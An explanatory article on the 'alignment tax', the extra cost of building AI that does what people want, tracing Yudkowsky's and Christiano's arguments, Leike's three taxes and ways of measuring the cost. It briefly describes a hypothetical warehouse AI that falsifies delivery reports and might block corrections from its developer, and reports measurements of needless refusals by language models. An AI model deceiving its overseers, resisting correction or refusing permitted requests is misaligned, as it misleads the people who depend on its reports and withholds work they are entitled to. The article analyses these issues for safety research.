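# The alignment tax: reducing the cost of safe AI or paying it

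## What is the alignment tax?

The alignment tax is the extra cost of building an AI system that tries to do what people want, compared with building the best system without that requirement. Some writers call it the safety tax. It matters because companies and governments choose which systems to build, and they may reject a safe design that costs much more than an unsafe one, even when everybody knows how to build the safe one. Researchers can reduce the tax by finding cheaper ways to align a system, or developers can pay it, whether by their own choice, by agreement with one another or because a law requires it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized this distinction in a 2019 talk.

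### Intent alignment and the unaligned baseline

Researchers use "alignment" in several senses. In Christiano's narrow sense, called intent alignment, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, regardless of its skill or knowledge. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. Better information would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one, so the cost of supplying that information counts as ordinary product development rather than as part of the alignment tax.

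Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise. Researchers have no settled way to tell what a neural network is "trying" to do, and people are often unsure what they want. Other researchers use a broader definition of alignment that includes working out which goals are worth pursuing, which would make the alignment tax larger.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how a system could end up unaligned without anyone intending it. In his example, an AI system runs a warehouse's logistics, and reports on its deliveries are sent to a data centre, where the developer uses them to train it further. The developer hopes the system's goal will be to deliver goods on time. Training might instead produce a system whose goal is to get good reports, which would give it an incentive to falsify delivery times. If the developer catches the fraud and penalises it, the system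 could learn to stick to logistics, or it could learn to prevent any further corrections from reaching the data centre.

For months the honest system and the dishonest one might look equally good on paper. To be confident of getting the honest one, a developer might have to check deliveries in a way the system cannot interfere with, collect more human judgements of its work, or delay its release for further tests. These steps all add to the cost, and a developer who does not insist on alignment can skip them. The system that developer would have built is the unaligned baseline, and the tax is the difference in cost between it and the aligned system.

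The baseline is whatever system the developer could have built by ignoring alignment. It need not be hostile, or even behave badly most of the time. Developers rarely build both versions, so the comparison usually involves some guesswork. The choice of baseline can also change the result a good deal, since almost any aligned system seems to have a low tax when compared with a poor alternative.

### What the tax consists of

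The alignment tax may take the form of extra developer time, extra computing power or worse performance, as well as money. The entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI alignment took place, warns that the word "tax" can mislead because it suggests money. The tax can also include delay. A company that spends four months checking a finished model may lose no quality and very little cash, but a competitor may take its customers in the meantime.

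The alignment tax can also include engineering difficulty. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's behaviour through its earliest training data, measures the tax by how complicated a safety technique is to implement and how much general capability it destroys. According to the paper, developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to implement and preserves capability. The paper has no data on which techniques developers adopted, though it is hard to see why they would behave otherwise.

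The LessWrong entry describes two extremes, "no tax" and "max tax". With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and takes no more money, time or other resources to produce, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. A method that leaves test scores unchanged but takes half a year to apply still imposes a tax. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the only alternative to an unaligned system is to give up the technology. The entry places the real situation between these extremes. Alignment can also make a system more useful than the unaligned baseline, which gives a negative tax.

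As an example in the middle of the range, suppose that an unaligned system needs 100 units of computing power and an aligned system of the same ability needs 110, so the tax is 10 units. Research might reduce the aligned system's requirement to 102 units, or all developers might agree to use the full 110.

Whether a developer builds the aligned system depends on its willingness to pay, the largest tax it would accept. A developer willing to spend 5 extra units will build the unaligned system when alignment costs 10 and the aligned one when it costs 2. Research can therefore succeed by bringing the tax below what developers will accept, even if it never reaches zero. Persuasion and law try to raise willingness to pay instead, in this example from 5 to 10 or more. The entry on the alignment tax at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, divides this effort into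 persuading individual actors and helping groups to coordinate. The distinction matters because a developer that would gladly pay alongside its rivals may refuse to pay alone.

### Why competition turns a cost into a danger

Many industries bear safety costs without much trouble. Alignment is harder because a developer who pays for it gets only part of the benefit, but would keep all of the savings from skipping it. Serious damage from an unaligned system may fall on everyone, including people who never used it and companies that took more care.

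In the example above, a developer who skips alignment can train eleven systems for the price of a careful rival's ten. Customers may well prefer that developer's product, since they can see its price and speed but have few ways to inspect what it is trying to do. Investors can move their money to the company that is growing faster. Once research has cut the cost of an aligned system to 102, skipping alignment is much less tempting, because it gets the developer only fifty-one systems for the price of fifty.

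States face a version of the same problem. On AXRP, Christiano expected governments to protect their domestic AI industries, because no state wants to rely on critical software during a conflict if it cannot maintain that software itself. A government with that worry may hesitate to impose a cost on its own companies that a rival state does not impose on its companies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the phrase "race to the bottom" for competition that drives actors to gradually cut safety precautions. It also notes that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. Such a race doesn't require bad intentions, since each developer may sincerely prefer that everyone accept the alignment tax and still conclude that accepting it alone would achieve little.

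Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made almost the same argument about itself. The first version of its safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, arguing mainly that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused and the rest did not, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Readers may give this argument less weight because Anthropic was using it to justify loosening its own commitments. Much of the policy concerns misuse rather than alignment, but the pressure it describes applies to both.

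In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as also warning that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI systems to improve AI systems.

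### Some terms from machine learning

Most published measurements of the tax come from experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and descriptions of them use a small set of terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build these models in stages.

In **pretraining**, the developer trains the model on huge amounts of text and other data so that it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. "Compute" usually means the computing resources that a training stage uses.

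**Post-training** is everything the developer then does to refine the base model. Much of it is **fine-tuning**, further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining but far more human labour, and most current alignment work happens at this stage.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) is a common form of post-training. People evaluate the model's answers, and training turns their evaluations into rewards and penalties that make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. RLHF therefore trains a model on human approval, which is a stand-in for what people want. The warehouse system that learned to produce good reports shows how a system can get approval without doing what people want.

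A **benchmark** is a standard set of test questions or tasks, such as school mathematics problems or programming exercises, that researchers use to compare models. **Inference** is the use of a finished model to produce answers, and **inference compute** is the computing power this takes. Whether a safety measure adds expense during training or during inference affects who bears the tax and when. An expensive training method is paid for once, however many people use the model, while a second model that checks every answer adds to the cost of each answer for as long as the product is on sale.

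Machine-learning papers tend to define the tax as the drop in a model's benchmark score after safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. A model that fell from 70 to 67 would have a tax of 3 points. The formula is clear and easy to apply, but its baseline is narrower than Christiano's. It compares a model with an earlier copy of itself, whereas Christiano asks about the best system the developer could have built by some other route. The earlier copy may also be partly aligned already. Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which their makers had already post-trained. The result therefore measures the performance lost to additional safety training, on top of whatever those companies had done.

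### Safeguards against misuse

An aligned system can still be dangerous. If it tries to do what its operator wants, it will try to help an operator who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers therefore train models to refuse certain requests and build filters that block harmful questions and answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These safeguards also make the system less useful, because filters slow it down and an overcautious model refuses innocent questions.

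This safeguard cost is different from the alignment tax, and a developer can incur either one without the other. A model that refuses every request for a weapon might still falsify the delivery times at a warehouse. Yet published work often uses one name for both. *Safety Context Injection* (2026), for instance, defines "safety alignment" as shaping a model so that it refuses or redirects unsafe requests, which describes a safeguard. Sun and colleagues likewise score safety with four tests that deal largely with refusals and offensive content, so the loss they call an alignment tax comes largely from teaching a model to refuse.

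The figures in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) show that a measured "alignment tax" can depend heavily on what counts as alignment. The paper compares ordinary models with "unaligned" versions of the same models, partly by how often each refuses to answer. On XSTest, a collection of prompts designed to expose needless refusals, the ordinary version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 21 percent of the prompts in Thai and the unaligned version refused none. The ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6 percent and the unaligned version 7 percent. Gemma's refusals are a real problem for Thai speakers, but they result from how one company trained its model to refuse. They are almost no evidence of what must be given up to get a model that tries to do what its operator wants.

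*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, notes that studies of the "alignment or safety tax" measure different aspects of the trade-off, and it cautions against assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable. The two costs can't always be separated, because the same round of RLHF may teach a model both to follow instructions faithfully and to refuse dangerous ones. The developer is also a kind of operator, so if it wants its model to refuse a customer, an aligned model would refuse.

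Supposing that every user of a system has good intentions helps with many of the unclear cases. The filter against weapons recipes would then have no purpose, so the developer could remove it and save the expense. The warehouse system would still need its independent checks as much as before, because users' intentions were not the problem there.

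## Where did the choice between reducing and paying come from?

People argued about the cost of aligned AI before they commonly called it a tax. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on alignment, argued on the website Arbital that a careful AI project would take much longer than a careless one. The EA Forum entry on the alignment tax lists his page as further reading and dates it to 22 February 2017. Yudkowsky treated the extra time as an ordinary fact of engineering. Over the next two years, Christiano came to treat the cost as something researchers could lower, and he presented this option alongside getting developers to bear it.

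### Yudkowsky's argument about time

Yudkowsky wrote for readers who accepted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. These readers agreed that a very intelligent system would not automatically have the same goals as people. Many of them still doubted that aligning such a system would add much development time, which puzzled him.

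He compared two projects. A responsible project hurries where it can, takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, and produces an aligned advanced AI. A reckless project cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it can do. Both have the same ideas about how to make AI systems capable and similar computing resources. He proposed that, in the ordinary case, the responsible project needs at least two years or 50 percent longer than the reckless one, whichever is less. He meant serial time, the length of a chain of steps that must follow one another, so hiring more people does not necessarily shorten it.

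The claimed delay is at least half the length of the reckless project if that project takes up to four years, and at least two years if it takes longer. If the reckless project takes two years, the responsible one would take at least three. The claim is quite modest for long projects, since a reckless project of ten years would mean a responsible one of at least twelve, an increase of only 20 percent.

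The success condition is also lenient. A project with a 26 percent chance of success would qualify as responsible, although it would probably fail, and a project that insisted on 90 percent would presumably need more time. But the responsible project may be building something less ambitious than its rival, which might save some work. Yudkowsky discussed the case of an AI system that only carries out particular tasks.

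Most of his case rests on comparisons with other kinds of engineering. He listed six demands that he thought normally add at least 50 percent to development time, even one at a time:

- safety of any kind
- reliable behaviour in new situations that nobody can test in advance
- reliable behaviour under strong forces
- avoidance of even a single catastrophic failure
- resilience when strong optimisation pushes the system into unusual states
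- conformity to complicated details of what the user wants

Aligning an advanced AI system could easily involve all six. His examples included space probes, which need exceptional testing because nobody can correct them after launch, and rockets, which would be far cheaper to design if explosions did not matter. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects through several reviews and careful approval of every element, which he said cost 100 times as much per line. He suggested that surgeons would need much less time if they operated on large plants and could kill 10 percent of them.

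He then described what might take up the time in an AI project. The developers might build a second AI system, trained on different data, to inspect the first for problems. They might have people review every major action, so the system could go only as fast as its reviewers. They might refuse to rent computers from a cloud provider they did not trust with their code. When something strange happened, they would stop to find out why, whereas a reckless team would try different patches until the program seemed to run again.

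The developers also could not save time by protecting only the weakest part, since they would not know which part that was. Yudkowsky's example was the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A team that does not fully understand its own design has to build in a margin of safety everywhere. He did not think this conclusion depended on his particular list, because anyone with a concrete plan for aligning an AI system would have some list of burdensome precautions.

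He also suspected that readers who expected alignment to add little time might be too optimistic, as people often are about schedules. He recalled an experiment in which students gave the same forecasts whether researchers asked for their best case or their average case, and the real outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst case. He asked readers to picture a project manager who must add a critical feature that affects every part of a program and make it highly reliable, with only 10 percent more time than a rival who leaves the feature out and cuts every corner.

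### How far the engineering analogies carry

These comparisons make it hard to believe that alignment would add no time, but they are much weaker evidence for 50 percent or any other figure. Yudkowsky picked examples that seemed obvious to him and did not look for projects in which safety had taken little extra time or money. The most striking number, NASA's factor of 100, is a cost per line of code. A project with enough money might pay for many reviews at once and lose far less time than that number suggests.

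The rocket comparison is also a poor guide to whether competing AI developers would do the safety work. A rocket that explodes is useless to the customer who bought it, so every rocket company has to do most of this work to stay in business, whereas an unaligned AI system might satisfy its customers for years. The comparison is still a reasonable guide to how much work it takes to make a novel machine reliable.

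The question to the project manager also assumes that alignment affects every part of the system. Yudkowsky imagined programmers assembling an AI from many components and approving each one. Developers of large language models mostly train a single network and then do much of their alignment work in post-training. That makes his picture look dated, but his proposition concerned superintelligence, which post-training may not be enough to align. Several of his precautions, such as a second AI that monitors the first, would apply equally well to a neural network.

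If the proposition is true, a responsible project that starts at the same time as a reckless one will finish second. If the reckless project needs three years, the responsible one needs at least four and a half. To finish first, it must start at least eighteen months earlier, or the reckless project must slow down. Yudkowsky's proposition does not account for how much alignment research other people might finish before either project begins, and Christiano built on that omission.

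### Christiano's case for competitive methods

In an essay from the same period, Christiano wrote that an alignment method would have to be secure, competitive and scalable to be worth researching. A secure method would prevent an AI system from trying to hurt people even in the worst circumstances, including when an adversary chose its inputs. A scalable method would keep working as the underlying machine learning became much more powerful.

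The competitiveness requirement concerns how much a developer has to sacrifice for safety. This matters because, as Christiano observed, anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. Ideally, an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. It would not need extra engineering for each new use, or much more data or computation, and developers could still use whichever techniques worked best. Christiano did not require the cost to be zero, and would have counted a method as a success if alignment's share of the total cost shrank towards zero as AI systems became more powerful.

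Christiano wanted researchers to make aligned systems as efficient as possible, mainly because he thought a developer could not safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone. If aligned systems are less efficient, the most efficient systems will come from whoever is willing to accept the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require every developer to invest in alignment, but Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between rival countries. He expected society to be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency, but thought that a larger loss would make coordination harder. He offered this as a plausible claim about politics and did not derive it from a formal model.

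Christiano also favoured a strict standard because he thought it helped researchers stay honest. They can tell fairly easily whether a method is plausibly competitive, but it is very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will be. If an alignment method forbids a certain training technique, for example, researchers can see at once that developers who use the technique may gain an advantage, but they cannot know whether that advantage will be 2 percent or the difference between a useful product and a useless one. In Christiano's view, people who decide that the disadvantage will "probably be OK" are likely to be too optimistic.

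This second reason also counts against precise forecasts such as Yudkowsky's. If nobody can estimate the cost of a known restriction on a known technique, we should have even less confidence in an estimate for a whole project that nobody has designed yet. The objection is somewhat weaker against Yudkowsky because he gave a minimum rather than a best guess.

The other two requirements also affect the cost. A method that stops working when AI systems improve has to be replaced or repaired, so its users must keep paying for alignment research to keep up. Christiano considered this acceptable if the continuing research was cheap compared with capabilities work, but he thought people could easily be too optimistic about that too.

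Insisting on full competitiveness may be too strict, because it could lead researchers to reject a method whose cost developers would have accepted. Christiano acknowledged that his requirements might be impossible to meet, but he still thought they were the right target because he saw no fundamental obstacle to meeting them. He also argued that if attempts to reduce the tax failed but showed exactly why aligned systems had to be more expensive, people could start building the institutions they would need to cope with that limitation.

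### The 2018 interview

Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, stated the choice almost in its final form in *Paul Christiano on finding real solutions to the AI alignment problem*, an interview that its Audible listing dates to October 2018. The interviewer was Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Christiano said that nobody knew how to build an AI system that was both as effective as possible and reliably beneficial, so anyone deploying AI would have to trade one off against the other. Competition would push them far towards effectiveness. Either they would have to coordinate to overcome that pressure, or researchers would have to "make technical progress so there's not that trade-off".

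He illustrated what the trade-off might look like with an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument from physics that no human can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can reject everything they do not understand. Rejection is the cautious policy, but it permanently rules out a large share of what the system could do for them, a loss that in later terms is a performance tax.

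When Wiblin asked whether an arms race was the key problem, Christiano answered that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He meant more than military rivalry. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, he suggested, a cautious person could stay on their own land and develop AI as slowly as they liked. In the real world, though, faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of resources, many of them still unclaimed. A country ten years ahead of another would probably expand into space first and end up with more of the resources there.

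A moment later he qualified the claim. Most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without rivals. His off-the-cuff guess was that without competition the problem might be "a third as large or something like that". The qualification matters for the choice between reducing and paying because an agreement among rivals could remove much of the pressure they put on one another and still leave them impatient. Reducing the alignment tax would help with the impatience too, since a developer in a hurry would gain less by skipping alignment.

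Christiano also doubted that a careful developer would have much time to spare. He thought the first developers of advanced AI would probably be working in a world already full of AI systems almost as good as theirs. He considered this much more likely than the huge lead some people expected, which would let those developers go slowly and be choosy about how they used their AI. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use a technological lead to pay the alignment tax. If Yudkowsky was right about the delay and Christiano about the size of leads, a careful developer acting alone would usually run out of time.

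### The tree in the 2019 talk

Christiano brought these ideas together in 2019 at EA Global San Francisco, an effective altruism conference. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry lists his talk as the earliest recorded use of the phrase and quotes his definition, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the entry, he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2017 argument, although his page framed it in terms of development time and did not use the phrase.

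Under his username, paulfchristiano, he posted the slides and a link to the talk that October in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The transcript, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), followed on 3 April 2020. The main slide was a tree that divided the goal of making AI go well into smaller problems. Its upper branches look like this:

- Make AI go well
  - Make AI competent
  - Make AI aligned
    - Pay the alignment tax
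    - Reduce the alignment tax
      - Advance algorithms that are already alignable
      - Make existing algorithms alignable
  - Cope with the impacts of AI

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had introduced the tree to readers of his newsletter in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019). He summarized the talk in more detail in the Alignment Newsletter of 15 April 2020. According to his summary, Christiano put most work on making systems reliable under competence rather than alignment, along with understanding humans well, so neither adds to the tax. In a comment on the 2019 post, Shah wrote that he suspected coping with the impacts of AI would also need its own work, and that Christiano had run out of room on the slide.

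The branch on paying the tax covers persuasion and agreements. Shah's example of an agreement was the OpenAI Charter of 2018, in which the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building highly capable AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A promise like that could make a rival less afraid of losing the race by taking the time to be careful, but it would not reduce the alignment tax itself.

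**Advancing alignable algorithms.** Some ways of building AI may be easier to align than others, for example because people can read a system's beliefs and see why it makes its decisions. If these methods perform worse than the alternatives, researchers can try to improve them. Suppose the best alignable system scores 80 on some measure of usefulness and the best system of any kind scores 100. The tax is 20 points, and raising the alignable system's score to 95 cuts the tax to 5. But other systems keep improving too, so the tax can still grow. If the best system of any kind reaches 120 in the meantime, the tax is 25 points.

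**Making existing algorithms alignable.** Researchers can instead start with the methods that already work best and look for a way to align them. Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the ideal would be a recipe for aligning a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks through rewards. Any improvement to the ordinary algorithm would then automatically improve the aligned version. In the example above, if the original's score rose from 100 to 120, the aligned version's score might rise from 98 to about 118. Christiano did his own research on this branch. It fits the standard he had set in his essay because such a recipe would let developers use whatever technique turned out to be best.

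Further down, the tree divides algorithms into planning, deduction and learning. Christiano concentrated on learning, where he distinguished two alignment problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure the trained system pursues that objective, including in situations it did not meet during training.

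Outer alignment is easier when a human teacher can demonstrate or judge good behaviour, and much harder when the system has to do things that no human understands. If aligned systems could never surpass their human teachers, the alignment tax would keep growing as unaligned systems pulled further ahead. Christiano considered three ways past this limit: having the system extrapolate from what its teacher showed it, having it work out what people really value and pursue that, and building a better teacher, which was the option he favoured.

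His method for doing so was amplification, which he had described to 80,000 Hours the year before. At first the AI system is weak and a human can supervise its training. As it improves, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, becoming a more capable supervisor for the next round of training. By the end the copies do nearly all the supervising. The hope is that the supervisor remains more capable than the system it is training and that the system stays aligned at every step. A failure at one step could spoil all the later ones, because the next supervisor would consist largely of misaligned assistants.

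Shah liked the tree but noticed that its upper branches took little account of how AI systems would work. He was not sure it would suit the risks from, for example, a very powerful system based on deduction. He also pointed out that better coordination could help in more than one place. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because of worries about misuse. He thought the debate over its release had improved people's ability to pay technical taxes, by giving researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text. He thought it had also improved their ability to handle the impacts of AI, by helping developers coordinate on when to hold a model back. The two examples could equally be swapped, since detecting machine-written text is a way of handling AI's impacts and holding back a model is a cost to its developer.

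Later reference works changed the wording. LessWrong came to describe paying the tax as having the will to pay it, and reducing the tax as getting it low enough that developers would be willing to pay. Both descriptions mention willingness to pay, which Christiano's tree had left implicit. Wiktionary now defines the tax as a cost to an AI system's capabilities from aligning it with "human ethics and morality". That definition omits delay and money, and it sets a far more ambitious goal than intent alignment.

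### From a required lead to a research target

Yudkowsky and Christiano contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Yudkowsky compared two projects at a single moment, given what the world then knew about alignment. His figure could be right for a project that started tomorrow but much too high for one that started after ten more years of research. He also wrote that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50 percent more development time in practice.

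Yudkowsky and Christiano differ more on whether research can remove most of the alignment tax before developers need it to. Yudkowsky's strongest reason for expecting a large delay was that a team that does not know which part will fail has to strengthen every part. Research that identified the dangerous parts would let developers drop many of the other precautions, so his argument gives a reason to do that research early. But he expected that a project on a short deadline would lack this understanding, and that one of its important ideas would take several times as much work as planned. Christiano's preferred branch depends on finding a general method in advance that developers could apply to new systems without starting again each time.

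## How is the tax measured?

Yudkowsky expressed the alignment tax in years, while Christiano mostly thought of it as lost efficiency. Neither can be calculated from the other, because how late a project finishes doesn't determine how good its product is. Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, separated the kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from the early days of ChatGPT.

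### Performance, development and delay

Leike's **performance tax** is the ability a system loses through alignment. A model has a performance tax on a capability if its aligned version scores lower than its unaligned version. He defined the tax separately for each capability, so the same model can have a tax on translation and none on arithmetic.

The **development tax** is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and the wages of the people who judge its answers. The **time-to-deployment tax** is the calendar time needed to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. A developer can sometimes lower one tax by raising another. Hiring more people to judge answers raises the development tax but may shorten the delay, and releasing the model after less training saves time but may leave it performing worse.

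Leike gave rough figures for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse much of its data and code.

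These figures are dated and describe one company's early work with one method, and the top of his cost range is four times the bottom. His reasons for expecting the costs to change are more useful today. He thought most of the development cost did not depend on model size, so making the same improvement to a model ten times larger would take a similar effort. If that model also cost ten times as much to develop, the tax would fall from 5–20 percent to 0.5–2 percent. But he expected companies to put more work into aligning their larger models, because the larger investment would justify it.

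The delay is harder to reduce because many of the steps have to happen in order. OpenAI's staff collected prompts and examples of good answers, fine-tuned the model on them, and then collected people's comparisons of its answers. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then trained the first model with reinforcement learning against the reward model and had people evaluate its answers again. Most steps needed several attempts.

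Leike warned against assuming that the delay, which had fallen from nine months to three, would keep falling. He argued that the same techniques would eventually stop working on more capable models. Once models did tasks that people struggled to evaluate, developers would need AI systems to help with the evaluation, and they were still building the tools for that. The delay had fallen by six months because developers were repeating a familiar method, and a new method could bring much of the delay back.

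His performance tax also covers more than intent alignment. He cites DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Those restrictions guarded largely against misuse, so most of that loss came from safeguards rather than intent alignment.

### Which cost decides a competition

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) had already drawn almost the same distinctions, but he started from what it takes to beat a rival. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can create it about as soon. He then asked which of these would matter most in different futures.

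In one scenario, an AI system reaches a level at which it improves extremely quickly, and whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage over everybody else. The completion date matters most here, so a project that took 100 days longer would lose even if its system were twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, AI systems gradually take over the economy across several decades. A delay of 100 days would hardly matter, and the most popular designs would have the best combination of quality and price. Kokotajlo also imagined a struggle of almost ten years between a few powerful factions, whose leaders would want the most capable AI advisers and care much less about what they cost.

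He used these scenarios to compare alignment methods, though he called his judgements "hot takes". He thought that training the best available systems to have human values would be slow to get right but would then add little cost and lose little performance, which would suit the gradual scenario. He expected Christiano's amplification method to be ready sooner but to produce more expensive and less capable systems. Those systems could still be good enough in the sudden scenario, as long as they were capable enough to start the rapid improvement. The harm a tax does therefore depends on the kind of competition as well as the size of the tax, so a 20 percent higher price could be ruinous in one scenario and trivial in another.

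In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at which part of an alignment proposal might make it uncompetitive. He assessed each proposal on two criteria. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if everything worked, could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

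One of Hubinger's eleven proposals is a version of Christiano's amplification in which the model learns to imitate its assisted human teacher, with regular checks for deception. The training would be uncompetitive if models rarely passed the checks. The finished system would be uncompetitive if some important problems needed flashes of insight that people could not reproduce by splitting the problems into smaller questions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Hubinger explained that a proposal with poor training competitiveness needs a better training process, while one whose finished system is of little use needs a stronger objective.

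Hubinger thought his "training competitiveness" category roughly combined Kokotajlo's "cost" and "date" categories. Kokotajlo replied that his categories and Hubinger's would differ if running the system were an important part of its cost, although he expected the cost of creating it to matter much more. For example, a second model that checks every answer doesn't fit very well into either of Hubinger's categories, but it counts as a cost in Kokotajlo's.

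*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps Hubinger's distinction, renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness", and treats both kinds of competitiveness as ways of avoiding too large an alignment tax. The paper proposes using language models only to predict what humans would write, and never what other AI systems would write. The hope is that this would only slightly reduce performance on anything a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years. Beyond that level, the method stops working. The performance tax of such a method could therefore be close to zero for one generation of models and prohibitive for the next, so a measurement on the earlier generation would be a poor guide to the later one.

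### Converting lost performance into compute

A company whose model loses 3 points on a benchmark might lose 1 percent of its customers or half of them, so Leike suggested measuring how much extra inference compute the aligned model needs to regain the original score. If it needs T percent more, the alignment tax is T percent. Compute has a price, so a developer can convert this figure into money.

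His examples use best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers to a question and a scoring system picks the best. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question to match the unaligned model's single answer, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100 percent.

In his other example, the aligned model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks and a single answer on the rest. Assuming every answer costs the same, the total is:

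0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the baseline

The tax is therefore 30 percent. Leike multiplied 4 by 10 percent and got 40 percent, but this counts all four answers as extra, even though the unaligned model would have written one of them anyway. A reader pointed out the mistake in a comment on *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*. In general, if a share p of tasks needs N answers and the rest need one, the tax is p × (N − 1).

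The formula leaves out the cost of scoring the answers. It also assumes that the developer knows in advance which tasks need extra attempts. A developer who didn't know would have to run best-of-4 on every task, which would raise the tax from 30 percent to 300 percent.

A more serious difficulty is that extra compute may not restore the lost performance at all. The scoring system is imperfect, so the more answers it scores, the more likely it is to rate a bad one highly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) tested the technique on mathematics and general knowledge with up to 8,192 answers per question. Performance rose steadily with the number of answers for some combinations of model, task and scoring system but not for others. The paper also introduces another way of choosing answers, which improved much more reliably. So the tax on a given model can depend on how well its developer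 uses the extra compute.

Best-of-N also depends on the answers differing, and alignment training can make them more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the version its maker had trained to follow instructions. Each version answered 200 questions ten times, and the researchers grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the instruction-trained model's fell into 3.58. All ten of the base model's answers fell into a single group on 1 percent of the questions. For the instruction-trained model, this happened on 28.5 percent, and on those questions choosing the best of ten answers would be little better than generating one.

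Christiano also preferred to put performance and cost on one scale. In the LessWrong discussion of *Three kinds of competitiveness*, he wrote that people can usually trade one for the other, so he thought of a system as "competitive with X% overhead". He warned against stretching this idea to very large gaps, because we can imagine spending 10 percent more on a technology but have little idea how to sensibly spend 1,000 times more. He suggested measuring large gaps as a series of 10 percent steps, each from one technology to the next.

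Kokotajlo answered that the exchange rate depends on the competition. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in his gradual scenario, or to one percent in the struggle between factions. He would rather report the two figures separately, such as "Y% more compute, but is Z% more capable". Leike's measure avoids part of this problem because it is the amount a developer must spend to regain a particular score, whatever that score is worth to customers. But it cannot be calculated if the score is unattainable.

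### Christiano's test for growing costs

A single percentage can't show whether alignment will become more or less affordable as AI systems grow. Christiano's requirement that alignment's share of the total cost should shrink towards zero does address this. If C is the total cost of a system and A(C) is the part of it that goes to alignment, a method passes when

A(C) / C → 0 as C grows.

The alignment cost may keep rising, as long as it rises more slowly than the total. Christiano included in this cost continuing alignment research and the extra expense of running the system. The table shows alignment's share under four invented patterns, with C in millions of dollars.

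| Alignment cost, A(C) | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Rising more slowly than C: √C | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| Proportional: 0.1 × C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Rising faster than C: C² / 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

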